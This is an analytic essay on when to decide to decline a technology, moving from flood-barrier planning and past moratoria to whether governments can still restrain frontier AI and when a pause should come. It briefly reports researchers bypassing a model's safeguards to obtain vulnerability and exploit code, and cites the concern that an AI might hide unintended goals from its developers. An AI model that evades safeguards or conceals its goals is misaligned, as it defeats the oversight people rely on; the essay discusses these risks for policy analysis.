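Suppose that in 2026 an agency expects the window for declining a technology to close in 2041. A ban would take six years to draft, pass and bring into force, and the agency adds a three-year margin, so it must decide by 2032. In 2029 it finds that the technology is spreading faster and now expects the window to close in 2037. That leaves eight years when the agency needs nine, so the decision is already a year overdue. If the agency acts at once, the ban will take effect in 2035, two years before the window closes.

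The right margin before the forecast closing date depends on how wrong the forecasts tend to be. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, a two-year margin leaves a 16% chance of acting too late, and a four-year margin leaves 2%. But a longer margin means deciding earlier, with less knowledge.

The agency must also allow for the gap between reviews. If it checks only every five years, it should decide in 2031 even if the forecast is still 2041, because a ban takes six years and only five would be left at the next review in 2036.

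The rule fails when a window closes suddenly and unpredictably. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody publishes a complete design for a dangerous device. The average wait is ten years, and if nothing happens this year, the average remaining wait is still ten years. An agency that needs nine years will therefore never find that its decision is due, even though there is a 47% chance that the design will appear during the six years a ban takes. The agency should ignore the expected date and weigh that 47% against what would be lost by declining now.

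### Adaptive pathways

Water planners have developed the idea furthest. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe a method for making long-term plans when nobody can say which future will arrive. In outline, the planners:

1. Set objectives, such as how often a city may flood, and describe a range of possible futures.
2. List the actions they could take.
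3. Work out the condition under which each action would stop meeting the objectives. A sea wall might fail once the sea has risen 50 cm, in whatever year that happens.
4. Use the possible futures to turn that condition into a range of dates, the action's "sell-by date".
5. Draw a map of the possible sequences of actions, rather like an underground railway map, showing where they could change from one to another and which early choices would cut off later ones.
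6. Choose what to do first, which options to protect, which signposts to monitor, and which values of those signposts will trigger the next action.
7. Carry out the plan, monitor the signposts and revise.

The lead time determines where to put the trigger. If replacing the sea wall takes 30 years and the sea is rising by 5 mm a year, it will rise another 15 cm during the work, so the planners must start when the rise reaches 35 cm. At 10 mm a year they must start at 20 cm. So they have to monitor how fast the sea is rising as well as its level.

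The same steps could apply to declining a technology. A voluntary halt like the one on recombinant DNA in 1974 works only while few laboratories can do the research. The signpost would be the number of capable laboratories, and the trigger for preparing a law would be well below the number at which a voluntary halt stops working.

### The Thames Barrier

London has one of the best-known plans of this kind. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river near Woolwich, shuts out storm tides that would otherwise flood much of the city. In 2012 England's Environment Agency and its partners published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting the estuary as the sea rises. Its largest decision is whether to upgrade the barrier or build a new one.

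The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Its monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the flood walls, the number of people living behind them and public attitudes to flooding. Barrier closures are limited to an average of 50 a year, because frequent closures make the barrier expensive to maintain, obstruct shipping and leave less time for repairs. The plan fixes how high the defences must be at each stage, so reviews change only the dates.

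Those dates have moved a good deal.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Officials' view reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded or new barrier needed by | 2070 | 2070 | 2050 to 2060 |
| Time from decision to operation | 20 years | 30 years | Up to 30 years |
| Latest date for deciding | 2050 | 2040 | 2020 to 2030 |

The Environment Agency first brought the decision forward to allow enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, which gave no reason to alter the 2070 date. The 20 years allowed in the first plan were always optimistic, since the existing barrier came into operation 29 years after the 1953 flood that led to it.

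The second change is not yet official. The Greenwich Wire (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that senior agency officials have told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close more often than expected. A new one could take 30 years to build, which would put the decision date between 2020 and 2030. That date may already have passed, but the published plan still gives 2040. According to the same report, closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. Higher walls upstream would let the barrier close less often, but they are not due until 2050, so it could operate above its limit for 15 years.

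The reviews have also tended to run late. In 2021 the Environment Agency expected to publish the updated plan in 2022, but it appeared in April 2023. The next monitoring review was planned for 2025, and the agency published a summary in August 2026. Setting a decision date also doesn't secure funding. According to Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, the estimated cost of a replacement has more than doubled to at least £20 billion, and nobody has settled how to pay for it.

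The plan has still done better than one without dates would have. Regular reviews made the agency check its assumptions, and in 2023 it found it needed ten more years while the new deadline was still 17 years away.

### Why the sea is an easier subject

At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year relative to the land between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The rise is speeding up but is still gradual, and what planners write does not affect it. But a company that knows which number will trigger restrictions can stay just below it, dispute how to measure it or hurry to finish first. AI developers, for example, run many of the tests that serve as triggers for their own models.

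People also agree that a flood in central London would be a disaster, but they may still disagree about whether a technology is harmful long after it is entrenched. And London can raise its defences without asking any other city to do the same.

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, offers a more general way to tell the easy cases from the hard ones. He points out that a new technology need not bring a new kind of risk. If it does harm through flows of energy or materials that scientists already understand, they can often predict the damage, and regulation usually catches up. He thinks most regulatory successes of the previous forty years were of this type. Regulators had more trouble when the harm came about in a previously unknown way, as it did with CFCs, or depended on how people chose to use a technology. They also struggled with fields such as nanotechnology and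 AI, where one name covers many activities.

Rising seas are an easy case, unlike most technologies that anyone would want a decision date for. An institution can still estimate its own lead time. That was the first number to prove wrong in the Thames plan, which suggests that an institution should start there.

### Bodies meant to give notice

Somebody has to make these estimates. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for early warning of the effects of new technologies. Its legal duties, quoted in CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, included identifying "existing or probable impacts of technology" and, where possible, establishing cause and effect. They did not include estimating when a technology would become hard to control.

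The office produced between 750 and 800 reports in 23 years. Its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted it to set its own broad agenda, but the members of Congress on its board objected and he left after barely a year, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*. His successor, John Gibbons, returned it to answering requests from congressional committees. This was politically safer, but committees mostly ask about things that already worry them, so their requests come rather late for the office to give an early warning.

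Vary Coates wrote in The Scientist that a report occasionally had a clear effect on Congress. One likely example is the office's 1983 study of lie detectors, which found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them. Parson is more critical of technology assessment in general, saying that it has rarely informed decisions in advance and has instead drifted towards easier questions or empty procedure. Its influence is hard to measure because no law results when a report persuades a committee to drop a bad idea. However good a report was, Congress did not have to decide anything in response.

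The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting Congress's own spending. The day before, Congressman Amo Houghton had praised its more than 200 staff in a tribute (Houghton 1995, *In Memoriam*). Some members had complained that its reports took too long to be useful. Part of its work passed to the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 (Sargent 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). The old office had averaged more than 30 reports a year.

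Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law. These steps trigger the review, so nobody has to forecast a closing date. The first review should come before the state has built a factory or trained a unit that it would be reluctant to give up.

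The duty is weaker in practice than it sounds. Only a minority of the member states are known to have a regular procedure, and each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result. The duty also covers only whether a weapon is legal, and every country could be better off without a legal weapon.

The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. In 1988, seven years before blinding lasers were banned, the Army's lawyers concluded that using lasers against soldiers' eyes was lawful. The review came in plenty of time, but the lawyers were asking whether existing law forbade such lasers, while the Red Cross was asking whether governments should make a new law before the lasers spread.

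### Parson's way out of the dilemma

Parson would bring the warning and the power to act closer together. He wants more exploratory risk assessments, in which experts can ask how people might want to use a new capability without first meeting the usual standards of scientific proof. He also wants governments to be readier to impose controls early, including on research, before they know exactly which controls they need. Some of those controls will be wrong, so regulators must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them. He would also give expert bodies more authority, including some power to decide which technologies and uses a rule covers.

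The last proposal is to shorten the lead time. In the earlier example, an agency that needs six years to get a law must decide in 2032. If it could impose the ban itself within a year, it could wait until 2037 and have five more years to learn. A government that wants to keep its options open may therefore gain more by speeding up its own procedures than by improving its forecasts.

Parson admits that all this has drawbacks. Companies would need some way to appeal, unelected experts would gain power at the expense of legislatures, and researchers would lose the presumption that they may proceed unless somebody shows a strong reason to stop them. The NIH used its power to loosen rules well when the evidence on recombinant DNA proved reassuring, but a regulator under industry pressure could loosen rules just as easily.

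### Expiry dates and open-ended moratoria

A moratorium postpones a decision, so somebody has to settle when the question will come up again. The European Union set no date for returning to the question when it stopped approving genetically modified crops after 1998, and it never formally adopted a moratorium. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block new approvals, declared that they would do so until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products.

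Anyone could at least observe whether this condition had been met. The rules took effect in April 2004, and in May the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food, acting alone because governments had failed to agree. Farmers still could not grow the sweetcorn. The EU approved no new crop for cultivation until 2010, when it approved a potato, and a court annulled that approval three years later. The declared condition had been met, but many governments still had other objections.

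The halt did keep open the choice not to grow modified crops. Between 2000 and 2004, the share of American soybean plantings that were modified rose from about half to 85%, while European farmers grew hardly any modified crops and so had little to lose from continued refusal. But the EU had approved imports of a modified soybean in 1996, and its livestock farmers came to rely on such imports for feed. The United States, Canada and Argentina also complained about the halt to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that it had caused undue delay but did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

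In 2005 Swiss voters approved a ban on growing genetically modified crops that would expire after five years, and the government paid for a research programme to study the risks and benefits. The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to the modified plants. Parliament extended the ban anyway, and by 2021 had done so four times. The expiry date forced Parliament to vote again each time but did not make it act on the research.

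An open-ended moratorium and one with an expiry date differ mainly in who has to win the next vote. The technology's supporters need a majority to end an open-ended moratorium, and a determined minority may be able to stop them. If there is an expiry date, opponents need a majority to extend the moratorium, and without one it lapses even if nobody has learned anything. Companies can also prepare for a known date and expand quickly once it passes.

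A moratorium should therefore last long enough for both the research and the decision that follows it. If the research takes three years and a permanent law takes two, a three-year moratorium will end just as legislators begin work, and the technology can become entrenched in the two years before the law passes. The moratorium needs to last at least five years, plus a margin, with the decision due at the end of the third year.

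## Is the chance to restrain frontier AI closing?

A moratorium on frontier AI will work only if governments can still enforce one when they decide they want it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) describes 15 ways they could lose that ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the most advanced AI development, but here he argues only for keeping a halt possible.

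### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett first describes the kind of restraint he has in mind. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would undermine the limit. They would also inspect one another, since no state is likely to hold back for long unless it knows its rivals are doing the same. People could go on using existing models.

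The scheme comes from a draft treaty that Barnett wrote with colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the level that would be banned.

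The treaty limits training because use is much harder to control. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but someone with a copy can run it on a few. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His broad definition covers any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either.

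He sorts the 15 developments into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread over many sites; research restrictions failing | |
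| Dangerous models | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Five developments are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. Restraint may still be feasible after a development that nobody can undo. For example, engineers will not forget how to train models efficiently, but governments can respond to each improvement by lowering the limit and inspecting more, until dangerous models need so few chips that nobody can find all the chips. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is reversible, but it makes a verified treaty impossible for as long as it lasts.

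The developments also cause one another. Barnett finds that eight of them can lead directly to somebody creating a dangerous model. He rates two of the eight, defeated monitoring and refused inspection, as reversible, but even a brief lapse in monitoring or inspection could have permanent effects.

He concludes that nobody can identify clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether a model could by itself set off dangerous AI development. Governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed a threshold, so he advises them to act early. For now that means tracking chips and AI capabilities, keeping chip-making concentrated, improving the monitoring technology and talking to China.

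These ratings are one researcher's judgement, without probabilities attached. MIRI's position is another reason to read them with some care, since Scher and colleagues call preventing superintelligence "the only acceptable solution". Still, Barnett gives reasons that others can check, so this qualifies as a warning of the first degree. In November 2025 he and his co-authors thought that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then, and nine months later he still thought that governments had an opportunity.

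His advice to act early is more persuasive than most worst-case reasoning because he asks for preparation, which costs less than declining the technology. He calls the costs relatively small but does not estimate them. Some of his measures, such as discouraging direct chip sales to small buyers and requiring chips to report their location at all times, would be unpopular and favour the largest companies.

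### Who has the chips

The measurements available by December 2026 show that restraint is becoming harder in most respects. There is much less evidence that it has become infeasible, and the figures on chips are mostly reassuring.

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records and production data. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could therefore cover most of the world's supply by counting those companies' chips.

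Inspecting only the AI laboratories would not be enough to restrain frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Others could train models on the rest, so a treaty would have to bind chip owners as well as today's developers.

Chip-making is even more concentrated. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, in 2025. The same four used only about 12% of the most advanced processor production, so tracking memory and packaging would be a better way to count AI chips than tracking processor production. China has not yet built a comparable industry. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026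 as the United States.

The number of chips that are hard to find can grow even as their share of the total falls. Barnett worries about the number, because a group trying to train a dangerous model in secret needs enough chips for one large run, whatever their share of the world's total. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the share outside the five big owners fell from 37% to 29%. If total compute grew 2.6-fold a year in that period, as it did in the latest year that Epoch AI measured, the amount outside the five still increased about fourfold.

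Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and would fill more than 41,000 groups of the largest size that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Smuggling can still leave traces in trade records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

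Legal sales, which at least come with records, also add to the number. In March the Institute for Progress (2026) calculated that a new American rule could permit exports of up to a million chips to China, giving Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as Chinese factories could supply that year.

Beijing presumably knows where many of the smuggled chips are, or could find out, and could declare them under a treaty it wanted to keep. It would be harder to convince Washington that it had declared them all. Inspectors would start without an agreed figure for China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* reports two estimates, 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips and 2.8 million from estimating workloads, while Epoch AI's median implies about 2 million. The definitions differ, since ChinaTalk's chip count includes computing power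 that Chinese companies rent from Western providers.

The number of untracked chips is a measure of how feasible a treaty is. So far the number has grown, which makes a treaty less feasible, and nobody knows how close it is to the level at which a treaty would stop working.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. Governments would want equipment that can tell whether chips are training a model or only running one, and that can withstand other states' attempts to defeat it. Barnett writes that this work still has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. If states did not trust the equipment, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it. People would then lose the use of existing models as well, which would make restraint a far greater sacrifice but not impossible.

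### Cheaper and more scattered training

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The highest estimate, from his colleague Aaron Scher, is for catch-up progress, meaning how much less computation it takes to match what somebody else has already achieved.

That range is wide enough to affect whether a treaty could take effect in time. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, 100 times the draft treaty's upper limit. If the number of operations needed fell threefold a year, developers could train the model within the limit after about four years and two months. If it fell 60-fold a year, they could do so after a little over 13 months. A treaty that took three years to bring into force would take effect about a year before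 that point in the first case and almost two years after it in the second.

Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues allow for that. But a lower limit covers more companies and universities, and eventually more inspectors have to look for smaller groups of chips. As long as governments can keep lowering the limit, algorithmic progress shows that restraint is getting harder. Somewhere before the point Barnett describes, where a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, it shows that restraint is no longer feasible.

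Training over many sites has a similar effect. If developers can combine small groups of chips over the internet, limiting the size of each group no longer limits the size of the training run. Barnett reports that both frontier companies and smaller organizations continue to publish better methods. One project he cites trained a model with 72 billion parameters in 2026 using computers whose owners did not need to trust one another. That is a notable size for such a project, but it does not show that anyone can train a frontier model this way. Governments could respond by lowering the size above which a group of chips must be monitored, or by having intelligence agencies look for secret projects. Both responses are expensive and intrusive, but they would keep some restraint possible.

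### Copies and automated research

Releasing a dangerous model would suddenly end the chance for restraint. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once thousands of people have a copy, no government can get them all back. Even a developer that kept its model private could not prove to another country that it had deleted every copy, because engineers make many during normal training.

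Barnett does not think that any existing system is catastrophically dangerous, so on his account this has not happened. The useful indicator is how far downloadable models lag behind the frontier. Tests run after the US government restricted an Anthropic model in June 2026 give a little evidence about this gap. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the software flaws that had alarmed officials. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series whose earlier K2.5 model is downloadable. The test covered one fairly simple task, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. But if downloadable models also follow the frontier closely on dangerous abilities, governments will have little time to act between the first private model with such an ability and the first one that anyone can copy.

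Automated AI research could shorten that time further. It would also weaken any limit on what human researchers may study, since a model could do the forbidden research while running on comparatively few chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. That pace cannot last long, since it would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year. Because the figure measures use of the agents rather than the speed of discovery, it is a sign that researchers are becoming dependent on AI but only weak evidence of how soon AI could replace them. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

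### Money and dependence

Investment is the clearest measure of the rising cost of restraint. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI chips would bring in nearly $500 billion in 2026, about half of all chip sales. It also reports that the ten largest chip companies were worth a combined $9.5 trillion in December 2025, up from $3.4 trillion two years earlier. A halt to new training would reduce that value considerably, and many pension funds and private investors own the shares. The companies also have the money to resist a halt. Barnett cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen in which one in four US federal lobbyists worked on AI.

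Dependence is harder to measure. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than computing power as a whole. Companies presumably install it because they expect customers to use it, though some of it may sit idle.

None of this makes restraint infeasible, and the proposed form would avoid some of the losses because people could keep what they already had, as owners of CFC refrigerators could. Investors would do worse than users, because many have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

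### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Two months before Barnett's analysis, the US government showed that it could cut off access to a frontier model in an evening. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order under export control law at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

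Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic considered the finding minor and objected to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

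The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. The order had a lead time of hours, while governments took 13 years to agree to start writing rules on autonomous weapons. It also shows that a product with many potential users can still be easy to withdraw. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and hardly anybody depended on it yet, as with the power station at Zwentendorf. Customers could go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect.

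But the order did not test the kind of restraint Barnett has in mind. It restricted who could use two models but left Anthropic free to train their successors. It worked because the models ran on computers the company controlled, so it would have been useless against a downloadable model. The government also did not have to ask another country to do the same. If officials wanted to keep the flagged ability out of foreign hands, they achieved little, because people abroad could get it from other models.

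The episode is better evidence that political attitudes had changed. The Trump administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but it was now deciding when some of them could release their products. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, also limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. By August the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was arguing that developers had no real choice about joining the administration's "voluntary" framework for new models.

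That makes declining the technology easier than it was a year before, though perhaps not for long. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the interventions as case by case and without clear rules. Officials can abandon this practice as quickly as they adopted it, and companies cannot tell in advance what would lead to a restriction. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

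### Voters and executives

Voters have shown even less enthusiasm for unlimited growth in AI. On 3 November 2026, they favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 restrictive measures, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain developments.

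More than half of the contests were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. On the day of the contests, the state also elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate after a campaign in which he called his opponent "the face of data centers".

These results count against one of Barnett's predictions. He expected that people might come to support continued AI development as they grew more dependent on it, although he added that job losses or misuse could turn them against it. Instead, opposition has grown along with use. But the voters were mostly worried about electricity, water, noise and land, which are not reasons to limit what AI can do. A developer could satisfy many of these voters by building somewhere else or supplying its own power.

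Opposition with other motives can still help. The car industry helped get lead out of petrol because it wanted to protect its catalytic converters. The votes made restraint politically easier by giving national politicians who want to slow AI a popular reason to offer. But they did not make it more technically feasible. Local bans do not reduce the world's supply of chips, and if they drive companies to build in many small sites or in other countries, they will make the chips harder to track.

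Some of the people with the most to lose from restraint have also come to support it. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September 2026 for companies to slow the improvement of frontier models, and that rival laboratories agreed. Barnett had assumed that AI companies would lobby against restraint, though he considered their influence reversible. If the laboratories keep to this position, governments will face less resistance than he expected.

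There is reason for caution. Each company says it would slow down if the others did, so its support commits it to nothing until there is an agreement. Three weeks after Amodei's call, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling every month. Chip manufacturers, investors and customers have not promised to slow down either.

### The call for a pause in 2023

The current alarms can be checked against a prominent earlier one. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, had come out the week before. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

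No major laboratory announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter's signatories had argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and that safety work needed time to catch up. They had not predicted an AI catastrophe within six months, though some people have treated the letter as a false alarm because none occurred in that time.

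They also did not argue that a pause would be harder to arrange later. The letter warned about harm, so it does not count as recognising in time that the chance to restrain frontier AI was closing. Later events can still show whether it was closing.

The chance to hold AI at the limit the letter proposed closed for good in January 2025, less than two years after the letter. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that was better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. After the release, no agreement could have kept AI at its March 2023 level, because anyone could download a better model.

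The chance to restrain frontier AI in general stayed open at least up to the end of 2026, so anyone who said in 2023 that it was the last opportunity was wrong. A pause had become more expensive, since the value of the largest chip companies had almost tripled by the end of 2025. But the US government had by then used a power over AI models that it had not yet tried in 2023, and several laboratory leaders were asking for a slowdown that their companies had refused.

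Amodei's view of that period fits both results. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised the exaggerated language of 2023 and 2024 but wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". If he is right, governments still have a chance to restrain frontier AI, but they would be stopping it at a much more dangerous level than the letter proposed.

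## Should a pause on frontier AI come early or late?

Governments that want to pause frontier AI must also decide how capable to let models become before they stop. Carlsmith (2026) writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how dangerous it is, and the ability to hold it back. Waiting to pause probably improves safety research and risk estimates, because researchers can study stronger models, but it makes AI harder to hold back.

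### Reasons to stop early

Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, argue that a government waiting for the last safe moment may miss it, because nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous. Stopping earlier also makes an agreement simpler, because inspectors do not yet have to control who runs a dangerous model. The test ban Bush suggested in 1952 had a similar advantage as long as nobody had a working hydrogen bomb.

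Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that states may build them as they come to see AI as strategically important. They also point out that training methods can improve in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. After another such jump, inspectors could have to find much smaller groups of chips, with little warning.

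*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for an immediate pause on frontier training at a conference panel in November. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection applies even more to a late pause. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres. If that number falls threefold a year, 16 chips will be enough in just under six years, and inspectors will have to search offices and universities. Scher and colleagues would restrict research to prevent this. That is also intrusive, though they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

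Waiting for better evidence may not help. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the answers to come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives one reason in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). An AI might realise that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and hide this until it no longer needed to. Waiting would then have little option value, because developers would discover the unintended goals only after they could no longer act on the discovery.

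### Reasons to stop late

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, nevertheless included a late pause in *AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026. The plan describes what they think should happen, not what they expect. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) would have arrived in 2030.

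*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that what researchers do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. If governments had paused AI before the invention of the transformer, researchers might have spent years studying systems that nobody builds any more. Stronger models could also do much of the safety research. A pause that comes too early may use up political support and a country's lead over its rivals without making AI much safer.

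The co-author gives a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal judgements, but because even the crude slowdown is rated much better than none, they are a better argument for running a pause well than for postponing it.

Agreements also tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades but expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another Plan A author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, an agreement made in 2029 has a 47% chance of surviving intact until 2040. If the models it holds back in its early years are too weak to teach researchers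 much, the agreement may end before researchers have done the most useful work.

Scher and colleagues doubt that stronger models will help so much. The first AIs that can do research as well as people may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and they may not solve the hardest safety problems quickly. More capable AIs would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to create.

Political support is easier to measure, and it has grown as models have improved. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, which they say do not yet exist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*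 (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also discussed the need to slow down, though no company could risk doing so alone.

This growth in support suggests that a pause may be easier to agree on later, but that is not a reason to turn down an early pause that governments are willing to accept. The employees were also asking for preparation, which has to start well before the pause.

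### What accumulates during a pause

A pause on training does not necessarily stop anyone from making more and better chips. When the pause ends, developers could use the accumulated chips to train much stronger models very quickly. Critics call this accumulation an overhang, and some think the resulting jump in capabilities could be more dangerous than the steady progress the pause interrupted.

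Precedents for rapid catch-up after a pause are hard to find. The Performance Curve Database and AI Impacts' study of discontinuous progress contain several hundred charts of improving technologies, but the closest match is the land speed record. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, mainly because of the Second World War, and it did not rise much until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, although it did not quite return to its earlier trend. Alcohol consumption did not catch up in this way after Prohibition. Americans drank less after it ended in 1933 than before it began, despite more than a decade of improvements in industry. Shipbuilding after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s might be another example of catch-up, but the figures are unreliable, and the Second World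 War would explain much of the growth.

Several things may explain why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people move elsewhere while it lasts, and manufacturers sell fewer of the components. AI accounts for a large share of demand for advanced chips, so a pause might slow progress in chips too. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post, predicts that investors would lose confidence and that a pause would probably turn into a long slump. A slump and a large overhang are unlikely to happen together, and which is more likely depends on whether companies keep buying chips during the pause.

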